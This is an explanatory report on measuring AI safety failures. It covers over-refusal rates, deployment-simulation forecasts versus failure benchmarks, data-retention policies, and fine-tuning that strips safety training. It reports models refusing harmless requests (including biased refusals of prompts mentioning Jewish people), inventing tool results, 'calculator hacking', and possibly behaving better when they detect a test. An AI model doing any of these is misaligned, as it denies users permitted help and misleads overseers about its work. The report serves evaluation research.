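Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with the rate of harmful replies to toxic requests (−0.03). Airavata refused more harmless requests than any other model but still gave harmful replies to more than a tenth of the toxic ones, while Qwen did well on both measures. The harmful-reply rates are less certain than the refusal rates because the two language models used to judge the replies often gave different ratings for harm.

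These results compare models from different companies, and some of the models are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The results therefore don't show that a developer can make a given model stricter without drawbacks. When a developer pushes one model towards refusal, it can refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones, as Gemma did in the PatchBench experiment.

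The unnecessary refusals also affected some groups more than others. On one test set, Llama‑3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Llama‑3 8B refused to respond to someone who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish. OpenAI's 2022 classifier had learned similar false associations with the names of groups.

Newer models have largely stopped refusing the harmless prompts in older tests, as Jordan found in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) with six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some of the remaining refusals happened by chance. When Jordan repeated the refused prompts four times, leaving out the clearly harmful ones, each model refused between 9 and 144 prompts on some attempts but not on others.

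### What blocked users report

In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected Reddit discussions in which users described their experiences with six tools for generating text and images, including ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney. They read a random sample of 130 posts and 3,839 comments about creative work.

Users reported many cases of the tools correctly blocking pornography, scams and hate speech. But users of five of the six tools also said the tools had blocked harmless requests. One person could not use the word "headshot" to ask for a portrait. Users of five tools complained of inconsistency, such as a filter that blocked a picture of one pair of superheroes getting married but allowed the same kind of picture of another pair.

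Users of all six tools complained that moderation ignored the purpose of their work. Horror stories, historical material and autobiographies conflicted with rules against violence or sexual content. The prompts often lacked the context that would have made these requests acceptable, just as a friendly text can lack the context that makes it threatening.

The researchers searched for words such as "censor" and "ban", so their sample contains many complaints. It can show what kinds of mistakes people notice, but not how often the tools make them. The posts also date from October 2024 or earlier, before OpenAI adopted safe-completions.

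Many users had no good way to report a mistake to the developer. Gao and colleagues read the policies of 14 tools and found that only five clearly described how to appeal, mostly against account restrictions. Only three mentioned giving feedback about a wrongly blocked request or output. Without such reports, a developer has to search its logs for unnecessary refusals, and the logs don't include requests that users decided not to send. One former user of ChatGPT's image generator described having an idea but not trying anything, out of worry that it would trigger another warning.

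## Deployment simulation, 2026

Rerunning past failures on each new model, as OpenAI does with old jailbreaks, is a good way to check whether old fixes still work. But a new model may also fail in conversations that earlier models handled well, and a collection of past failures doesn't include those. In 2026 OpenAI compared this kind of test with one in which the unreleased model wrote the last reply in each of a random sample of recent conversations.

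### Tests made from past failures

OpenAI used to test its models on a standard set of requests for disallowed content. By August 2025, when it released GPT‑5, its recent models scored close to perfect on it. OpenAI planned to stop publishing the results because they no longer showed small changes in safety.

The replacement, called Production Benchmarks, consists of real conversations that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI runs each new model on them without the filters that protect the released product. The score is the share of replies that do not break OpenAI's policy. The table combines results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026).

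| Category | GPT‑5.4 | GPT‑5.5 (April card) | GPT‑5.5 (July card) | GPT‑5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Violent wrongdoing | 97.1% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 100% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Extremism | 100% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Hate | 94.3% | 86.8% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Self-harm | 98.7% | 95.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Gore | 83.1% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Sexual content | 93.3% | 92.5% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
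| Sexual content involving minors | 96.6% | 94.1% | 93.8% | 97.3% |

GPT‑5.5's scores changed between April and July. Its self-harm score fell by 4.2 points, which is more than the difference between its score and Sol's. OpenAI retests the latest version of each older model and says that results vary somewhat.

The hate scores are even harder to compare. GPT‑5.5 scored low in April because the test counted translations of hateful text as failures, although OpenAI's policy allows them. By July OpenAI had merged its harassment test into the hate test. GPT‑5.4's score stayed exactly the same, so it probably comes from the old test, and Sol's from the new one.

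The fall in the gore score comes from a small test. All the published gore scores are multiples of 1/65, which suggests about 65 conversations. Sol would then have failed 19 of them and GPT‑5.5 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Luna, the cheapest model in the family, scored 58.5%, or 27 failures, which is harder to attribute to chance. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi worried little about gore that users request, but took the result as a warning sign that OpenAI might be failing to control something it was trying to control.

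In September OpenAI reported that GPT‑6 Astra matched or outperformed Sol across its safety tests. By then the score covered a model's actions as well as what it wrote. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in late October for GPT‑6.1 Terra, still includes a section on these challenging prompts.

### Why the scores do not describe ordinary use

OpenAI warns that error rates on the benchmarks do not represent average traffic. The difference is enormous, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found in June 2026 when they measured how often OpenAI's models broke the rules in real use. (Two of these OpenAI researchers, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, had also worked on the 2024 experiments with gameable users.)

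GPT‑5.4 failed in 16.9% of the benchmark's gore conversations, but only 13.7 of every 100,000 real replies contained disallowed gore, so the benchmark's rate was more than 1,200 times the real one. For sexual content, the benchmark's rate of 6.7% was about 60 times the real rate of 110.2 per 100,000. Ranking the two problems by benchmark score would have put gore first, although disallowed sexual content was eight times as common in real use.

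Testing on conversations chosen because a model failed in them also overstates how much the next model has improved. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to each of 10,000 borderline prompts. It fails about 100 times, and the developer saves those 100 prompts as a test. If the same model were run on them again, it would fail only about once. A successor that is no safer would therefore score about 99% and seem to have fixed nearly all the failures.

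A test made only from conversations where an old model failed can't detect its successor's new failures in other conversations. For example, the old model might fail in 50 of 100,000 conversations, and its successor in 10 of those 50 and 60 others. Total failures would rise from 50 to 70, but the test would show an 80% drop.

### Replaying real conversations

The alternative is to test the new model on ordinary conversations, most of which are harmless. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

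1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it, including the old model's reply.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI is not yet tracking.
4. OpenAI fixes its instructions for a grading model, which then counts each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
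5. After release, the same grading model checks real replies, and OpenAI compares the real rates with the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT‑5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT‑5, GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2. The sample came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI train on their chats, and it excluded business accounts and some other kinds of traffic.

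The grading model, GPT‑5, checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful replies, such as those that expressed hate or encouraged a delusion. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

Although one reply to a single prompt is weak evidence, sampling one reply to each of 200,000 random prompts gives a good estimate of the overall rate of harmful outputs because chance variation averages out.

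Models also rarely identify a replay as a test. When the researchers asked GPT‑5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. The figure was 99–100% for a selection of conventional tests, mostly of coding, mathematics and deceptive behaviour. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with real users. The selection did not include Production Benchmarks, whose conversations come from real traffic and so may be harder to identify as tests.

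In the replay, the new model writes only the next reply, and the earlier replies in the conversation still come from the old model. The replay may therefore miss harm that the new model would have done to a distressed user over 20 messages. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Step 5 is also a weaker check than it seems, because the same grading model produces both the forecast and the "real" rate, so any harm it misses is absent from both. The model can also flag harmless replies by mistake. Wrongly flagging one harmless reply in 10,000 would add 10 per 100,000 to a rate, which is more than the 3.7 per 100,000 that the researchers reported for unsafe help with self-harm. OpenAI acknowledges that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

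### Better at predicting the direction of change

For each launch, Williams and colleagues checked whether the replay and the benchmarks had correctly predicted which kinds of disallowed content would become more common. Over three launches, a real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay got the direction right in 12 of them, and the benchmarks in 7.

This is good evidence for the replay, though weaker than it looks from the totals. Nine of the 13 cases come from launches the researchers studied afterwards. For the other four, from GPT‑5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. The replay was right in all four and the benchmarks in two.

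Extremism accounts for three of the benchmarks' six misses. The extremism benchmark found no failures in any model from GPT‑5 to GPT‑5.4, so it could not predict a rise or a fall. Meanwhile, the real rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. GPT‑5.2's rate of 0.8 is only about two replies in 200,000. Excluding extremism, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the benchmarks in 7.

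With small changes included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the benchmarks in 16. For GPT‑5.4 alone, each was right in 7 of 9. The replay was therefore better mostly at detecting large changes, which matter more to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

Even when the replay predicted the direction of a change correctly, it could badly underestimate the size. Harassment more than doubled between GPT‑5 and GPT‑5.1, from 32.0 to 70.4 per 100,000, but in the replays it rose only from 27.5 to 38.6.

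### How close the forecasts were

The table compares GPT‑5.4's real rates with three ways of predicting them. All figures are per 100,000 replies. The last column shows GPT‑5.2's real rate, which a developer would predict by assuming that nothing would change.

| Behaviour | Real rate | Replay | Benchmarks | No change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
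| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 322.3 | 127.2 | – | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | – | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | – | 11.0 |

To turn benchmark scores into rates, the researchers fitted a straight line for each category to the logarithms of three earlier models' scores and real rates. Three points are very few for such a fit. GPT‑5.4 failed none of the test conversations about non-violent wrongdoing, and the rate forecast from the line was 0.7, about a sixteenth of the real rate.

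The replay gave better estimates than the benchmarks in six of the nine categories that both covered. If the two methods were equally good, the replay would have an average advantage this large about 5% of the time (p = 0.047).

That figure warrants some caution because of how the researchers made their forecasts. They registered the first ones on March 6, before GPT‑5.4's release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. After seeing those rates, they found and corrected a mistake in the benchmark estimates. The correction strengthened the benchmarks and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say that the corrected result should not count as confirmation.

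The forecasts made before the release did less well. They beat the benchmarks in seven of nine categories, but the average advantage could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.13). OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the GPT‑5.4 predictions preregistered but doesn't mention that OpenAI revised them after the launch.

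### Against assuming no change

Reusing the previous model's rates was a stronger baseline. The replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study provides no evidence that it was better overall (p = 0.66).

The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours, because of how the researchers scored forecasts. They asked how improbable each forecast made the number of cases that actually occurred. For rare behaviours, the penalty is very nearly

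*f* − *o* × ln(*f*)

where *f* is the forecast and *o* the observed rate, both per 100,000. (This leaves out a constant that is the same for every forecast.) For calculator hacking, *o* is 35.2. The replay's forecast of 1.7 gets a penalty of about −17, and the no-change forecast of 11.0 gets about −73. Lower is better, so the replay loses by 56 points. For self-harm, which is much rarer, the two forecasts differ by about a tenth of a point.

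On this scale, the replay lost about 100 points on made-up facts and gained 97 on lying about tools. It lost by 65 points across all 20 categories, so it would have come out ahead without the made-up facts category. The researchers had also made a copying error in that category, entering GPT‑5.2's rate as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was.

The replay beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where they changed less. Part of this difference is automatic, because a no-change forecast is less accurate the more rates change. A developer does not know beforehand how much they will change.

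A developer could combine the two methods by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's replayed rate to the old model's. For gore, GPT‑5.2's real rate was 11.4, and the replayed rate rose from 9.5 for GPT‑5.2 to 11.5 for GPT‑5.4. The combined estimate is therefore 11.4 × 11.5 / 9.5 = 13.8, and GPT‑5.4's real rate was 13.7. Over the nine categories of disallowed content with published figures, the geometric mean error would have been a factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.5 for the replay alone and 1.6 for assuming no change. Nine categories from one launch are too few to show that the approach would keep working.

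### An unrealistic setting caused the worst errors

A replay can be wrong because users' prompts have changed or because the replay's setting differs from the real product. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT‑5.4 replay its own conversations. The prompts were the same, so any gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the setting. To show the effect of changed prompts, they also compared GPT‑5.4's replayed rates on its own conversations with its replayed rates on GPT‑5.2's conversations.

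Imperfections in the simulated setting caused the largest forecast errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The worst actual forecast, for calculator hacking, was off by a factor of 21.

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. If the browser in a replay works differently, the model may have fewer chances to do this, which would explain why the forecast was so low. The researchers mainly suspect a simpler cause, which is that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's. They say they have since fixed this.

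Changes in prompts may matter more in other circumstances. These models were only a few months apart, and a new feature could alter what people ask far more than a routine update does. Jailbreaks also change quickly, and a replay of last month's conversations would miss any that have appeared since. Even under a single model, rates often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, so the researchers now think it may be better to replay only the most recent traffic.

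Coding agents are harder to replay, since they may use tools hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model use tools on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge that saw a real and a simulated run side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulating model the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

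By September, OpenAI was using the method on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its employees. OpenAI reported that GPT‑6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT‑5.6 Sol.

### When the two tests disagree

OpenAI had improved the replay by July. When GPT‑5.5 replayed its own conversations, the typical error was a factor of 1.2. But the method had changed too much for a fair comparison between the April forecasts for GPT‑5.5 and the real rates, so OpenAI left those forecasts unchecked. OpenAI predicted about 56 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT‑5.5 in the April card and 8.6 for Sol in the July card. Because these predictions come from different versions of the replay, the 85% difference may have little to do with the models.

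For Sol, OpenAI replayed the same traffic through the old and new models and compared the results. If the replay's setting halves both models' rates, the comparison is still right.

The replay and the benchmarks showed different problems. The replay predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from about 50 to 70 per 100,000, although Sol scored slightly better than GPT‑5.5 on the sexual content benchmark. The replay found no significant change in gore, although the benchmark showed an increase.

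The rise in sexual content could be due to chance. OpenAI used a 10% threshold for statistical significance and did not adjust it for testing many categories. At that threshold, if ten categories were tested and none had changed, about one would still appear to have changed. OpenAI decided that the rate was low enough to release the model whether or not the rise was real.

### Failures too rare to appear

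A replay can easily miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each reply, the chance that *n* independent replies contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about exp(−*np*), as in the catch-probability formula from the first section. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean sample is the one that satisfies

exp(−*np*) = 0.05, which gives *p* = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

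A developer that finds no failures in 100,000 replies can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. For a hypothetical chatbot that writes a billion replies a day, that limit would allow up to about 30,000 failures a day. If the grading model detects only half of all failures, the limit doubles to about 6 in 100,000.

The same rule limits what a small benchmark can establish. GPT‑5.4's perfect score for extremism seems to come from 53 conversations, since the imperfect scores for extremism are all multiples of 1/53. A model with no failures in 53 conversations could still have a failure rate of almost 6%, even on conversations just like those.

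OpenAI says its replays cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

New kinds of failure are harder still to detect, because nobody has told the grading model to look for them. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misaligned behaviour that appeared at least ten times. It found none in 700,000 real conversations with GPT‑5.4, but even on that assumption, this rules out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. The main evidence that the audit works is that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT‑5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly common, and OpenAI already knew about it when it ran the test.

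Developers can find rarer failures by replaying risky conversations more often than they normally occur and correcting for it afterwards. If a developer samples them at 100 times their normal rate, it counts each failure among them as a hundredth of a failure. The developer first has to identify the risky conversations, though, and a classifier used to pick them may miss those that look innocent.

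In the 2025 paper that supplied the first section's beta-test example, Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful reply, instead of recording whether one attempt did. These estimates are informative even when every reply in the test is safe. A developer can calculate the probability of a particular harmful text without generating it, by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word.

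The more queries a test includes, the higher the probability that the riskiest one produces the harmful reply. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 100,000,000 chance of producing it, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Ten times as many queries have halved the number of zeros, from eight to four. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. For the riskiest query, −log(*p*) falls as a power of the number of queries, so a developer can fit the pattern to a small test and use it to estimate the risk across many more queries.

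"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" made forecasts that worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as it had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power. These forecasts assume that later queries will be similar to the tested ones. A new jailbreak, or a new tool that lets the model do more damage, could make them wrong without any warning in the test data.

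### What outsiders can do

Only the developer can replay its own traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats that other researchers had used to study jailbreaks and feedback. They replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations using each of GPT‑5.1, GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4.

The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. With an error that large, if the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000, the actual rate could easily be 4 or 24. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

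Outsiders would also not have the models' private reasoning, which the grading model had read when looking for misaligned behaviour. Without it, the average error for the misaligned behaviour categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

With errors this large, the method can't show whether a new model is slightly safer than the last one. But an outside group could use it to detect a tenfold difference between two companies' models, and could give both models the same conversations, which neither company can easily do with its private logs. The method may work less well for companies other than OpenAI, because WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, and the researchers could check their forecasts only against ChatGPT's real traffic. WildChat consists of ordinary chats, so it is little help in predicting how a model will behave when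 it can edit files or send messages.

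## Conversations that developers cannot see or may not use

OpenAI can test its models on far more conversations than an outsider with WildChat, but its replay study still left out much of its own traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations from users who had opted out of training, Temporary Chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models. They also left out conversations with attached files, because their software could not yet process them. Coding agents appeared only in a separate experiment, which used 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees.

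If 40% of users opted out at random, the developer would lose little. In the first section's example, a request that occurs once in 10,000 conversations yielded 45 labelled examples per million conversations. It would now yield 27, which is still plenty. For a request that occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of getting any example would fall from an already low 4% or so to about 3%.

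Missing conversations matter most when a kind of harm is concentrated in them. Suppose they are 20% of the total, and harmful replies are five times as common there because people with something to hide prefer a temporary chat. If a developer measures 10 harmful replies per 100,000 in the traffic it can see, the overall rate would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 per 100,000, and more than half of the harmful replies would be in conversations it never examines. The developer could also overestimate the overall rate, since office work on business accounts may well produce fewer harmful replies than ordinary chat.

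Leaving out attachments can hide misuse. Someone might upload a former partner's calendar and ask for a summary, and the typed request would look harmless without the file. The chats that Anthropic may train on also exclude raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies it into the conversation.

A conversation can be missing from the retraining data because the developer never stored it, stored it but isn't allowed to train on it, or released a model that ran on someone else's computer. The developer has a different amount of information in each case.

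### What zero data retention leaves

Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. OpenAI trained its 2022 moderation classifier on production traffic before that rule took effect. By default, it keeps API logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It keeps no such logs for its moderation service, so when the service misses something in another company's app, OpenAI has no record of the mistake to learn from.

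Some business customers get a stricter arrangement called zero data retention. OpenAI promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) not to keep these customers' prompts or replies after processing a request, though automated safety systems still check each interaction. The one exception is for images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these for a person to review because the law requires the company to report such material.

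Checking interactions one at a time can stop an openly threatening message, but not a plan spread over several requests. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question on its own could come from a security engineer.

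On August 19, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system for monitoring customers' content for safety. The content stays in storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI the category and severity of any alert, but OpenAI's staff do not see the text, even after an alert.

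This may be enough to suspend an account, but it gives OpenAI nothing to retrain on. Nobody there can label the exchange, write a better reply or save it as a test for the next model. They also can't tell whether the alert was a false alarm unless the customer chooses to share the conversation. Customers who feel wrongly accused have more reason to share it than those whose employees did misuse the model, so the cases OpenAI sees probably overrepresent false alarms.

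OpenAI can also make particular models ineligible for zero retention after notifying the customer in writing. It may then keep the customer's content in encrypted logs that people read only if the law requires it. When reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep the content its classifiers flag and have people review it.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and replies for 30 days on its most capable models, including for businesses that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who submits slightly altered versions of the same request until one gets through. A filter that checks each request without keeping a record of it can't detect this repetition.

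By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, for example after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

As Anthropic expected, the rule was unpopular. Many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5, the first widely available model under the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of AI reasoning, would not run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

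Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that the company has since announced. The logs can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, Anthropic's automated systems monitor a rolling window of them, and alerts go to the customer's staff. This design is close to OpenAI's. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use even Fable 5.2 with zero retention for their own internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

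Neither version of the rule gives Anthropic new training data. The company says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. Thirty days of logs can help it catch an attacker, but it won't train the next Claude model on the outputs the attacker got.

### Stored but not for training

Anthropic changed its terms for personal Claude accounts in August 2025. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, it presented the change as a choice about whether it could train on users' new or resumed chats. New users would decide at sign-up, and existing users had until October 8. The company said training on these chats would make its detection of harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations.

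*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described the same change less favourably. Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if users turned the setting on, but the new policy allowed it to do so unless they turned it off. Wheeler works for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online services' terms.

The table combines these terms, from *How long do you store my data?* and Anthropic's other help pages, with OpenAI's API rules.

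| Conversation | How long the developer keeps it | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Claude chat, training allowed | Up to 5 years, without the user's identity | Yes |
| Personal Claude chat, training refused | 30-day retention period | No, unless flagged or sent as feedback |
| Personal Claude chat flagged as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years (classifier scores up to 7) | Yes, for safety models |
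| Personal Claude chat sent as feedback | 5 years | Yes |
| OpenAI API, default settings | Usually up to 30 days | Only if the customer opts in |
| OpenAI API, zero retention | Not kept, apart from the exception for images | No |

Google also keeps some chats longer than the user might expect, but because a human reviewer has read them rather than because a classifier has flagged them. The first section gives Google's retention periods.

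When a user rates a reply with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation and may train on it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, this also applies to business customers.

Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that even after a user opts out, Anthropic may use conversations flagged by safety classifiers to improve its internal safety models, enforce its policies or do safety research. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* confirms that this can include training models for the company's Safeguards team.

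Under this exception, most people who opt out keep their privacy, but the developer learns only from the cases its classifier already catches. If someone who has opted out asks for a veiled threat and the classifier scores it as safe, the developer cannot train on that example. OpenAI's 2022 method partly addressed such misses by labeling some texts at random. Anthropic's terms do not allow it to train on randomly chosen conversations from users who have opted out.

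### The case for the limits

People have good reasons not to want their conversations in a training set. They tell chatbots about illnesses, debts, affairs and suicidal thoughts. If they expect a stranger to read what they write, some will write less, including those who most need a careful reply. Businesses may be legally required to restrict access to their conversations. Anthropic's customers mentioned legal rules on who may see privileged material or drug-safety reports.

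The log may also describe people who never agreed to be in it. In the example of the frightening message, it might contain the former partner's name, workplace and daily routine. That person has an interest in the chatbot refusing next time, but also in not having those details stored in a database for five years. They can't opt out because they don't know the conversation took place.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most such logs because they contain information about identifiable people. A company needs a legal basis for each use of the data, so if it collected a message in order to answer it, it cannot assume that it may also train a model on that message. It should keep only the data it needs, and only for as long as necessary. Stricter conditions apply to data about sensitive subjects such as health, religion and sex life.

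One possible basis is consent, which people must give actively, so a box ticked in advance does not count. Another is "legitimate interests", which requires no consent, but the company must weigh its purpose against the effect on the people concerned, who can object. Wheeler found that Anthropic's email to users relied on a legitimate interest in making sure that AI has a positive effect on society. Few people would dispute that aim, but it is harder to say whether the company needs a particular person's chats to achieve it.

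People covered by the GDPR can also ask a company to delete their data. Anthropic says it answers within a month, or up to three for complex requests, but warns that these rights are limited and that acting on requests about training data is complicated. When a user opts out of training, Anthropic stops using their stored chats in future training runs, but the data remains part of runs already under way and models already trained.

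The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer that wants to treat it as anonymous has to show that the chance of getting anyone's data out of it is insignificant. The board also considered what people could reasonably expect to happen to their data, and it warned that unlawful training can make later use of the model unlawful. A developer that ignores an opt-out to catch more harmful replies could therefore put the model at legal risk.

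### Removing names and counting groups

Developers reply that they can learn from conversations without knowing whose they are. Before the replay study, OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and identifying information from the chats. Williams and colleagues published only overall rates and statistical comparisons. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID before using them for training, and filters or obscures sensitive data.

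Replacing personal details with placeholders protects people from casual recognition, but it is less reliable against someone who knows them. An acquaintance could recognize "the only vet in our village, divorced in March" without seeing a name. Removing details can also remove the evidence of harm. If a chatbot gives out someone's private address and the software replaces it with a placeholder, a reviewer can't tell whether the address was private, or even real.

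When a developer separates chats from user IDs, people working with the training data also can no longer see which chats came from the same user. This matters because a warning sign may appear in one chat and the harmful request in the next, as OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations showed.

Developers can also study groups of conversations instead of single ones. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude then writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups that come from too few people, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information before an analyst sees them. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, the system recovered the topics with 94% accuracy.

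Clio can reveal failures that a classifier misses, because it does not start from the classifier's scores. Anthropic found that its ordinary safety systems sometimes failed to flag harmful content when users asked for a translation, and that Clio detected these conversations. Clio also uncovered a network of accounts producing search engine spam, which a reviewer reading the conversations one by one would have missed because none of them broke the rules on its own.

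The system can miss rare harms because its privacy rule hides small groups of conversations. If it dropped any group with fewer than 25 conversations (an invented threshold), then in a sample of a million it could not show any harm rarer than about 1 in 40,000 conversations, even if it recognised every case. Jailbreaks that only a handful of people know would stay hidden until they spread.

An analyst who learns from a group description that harmful translations are getting through still needs examples to train the model on. The developer can write its own, as OpenAI did for self-harm in 2022, or look for them in chats from people who allow training. This is slower than copying a failure from the log, but it probably works well enough for a broad problem like translation. If an unusual failure depends on exact wording, the group description may leave out the wording that caused it.

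Clio limits what people at Anthropic learn, but privacy advocates could also object that the company still has to process the original conversations by machine to produce the summaries. Under the GDPR, that is still a use of personal data.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these arrangements helps when people run a model on their own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for download, it receives no prompts, replies or complaints from the downloaded copies. If someone uses a copy to write the frightening message, the developer has no log to search or account to suspend.

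Customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, by contrast, never receive the weights. Anthropic's retention rule still applies there to its most capable models, although the logs stay with Amazon.

The developer of a downloadable model can still collect some examples of failures by running a public chatbot on the same model, as Meta did with BlenderBot, or through red-teaming and reports from outside researchers. But the chatbot's logs are a poor substitute for logs of private use, because people who want forbidden content have good reason to run their own copy instead.

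Even when the developer finds a failure, it can fix only the next version. It can't recall the old one, and people who liked the old behaviour will keep using it. Whoever runs the model can just as easily switch off a separate filter published with it.

People can also remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small Llama 2 chat model on a small set of harmful examples, and the share of test requests it answered harmfully rose from 0.3% to 80%. When they instead fine-tuned the model on an ordinary collection of instructions, the share still rose to 16%. A hobbyist who only wants a model that follows instructions better may therefore undo part of the developer's safety work without noticing. Later training can similarly bring back a concept erased from an image generator.

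Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start is a more durable approach. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The models resisted as many as 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as models with safety training added afterwards. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so connecting them to a search tool would weaken the protection.

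This works without any logs, which is a large advantage when the developer can't observe a model's users. But it helps only with harms that depend on specialised knowledge. Writing a frightening message to a former partner requires only the ability to write a text message, which no developer can filter out of a chatbot.
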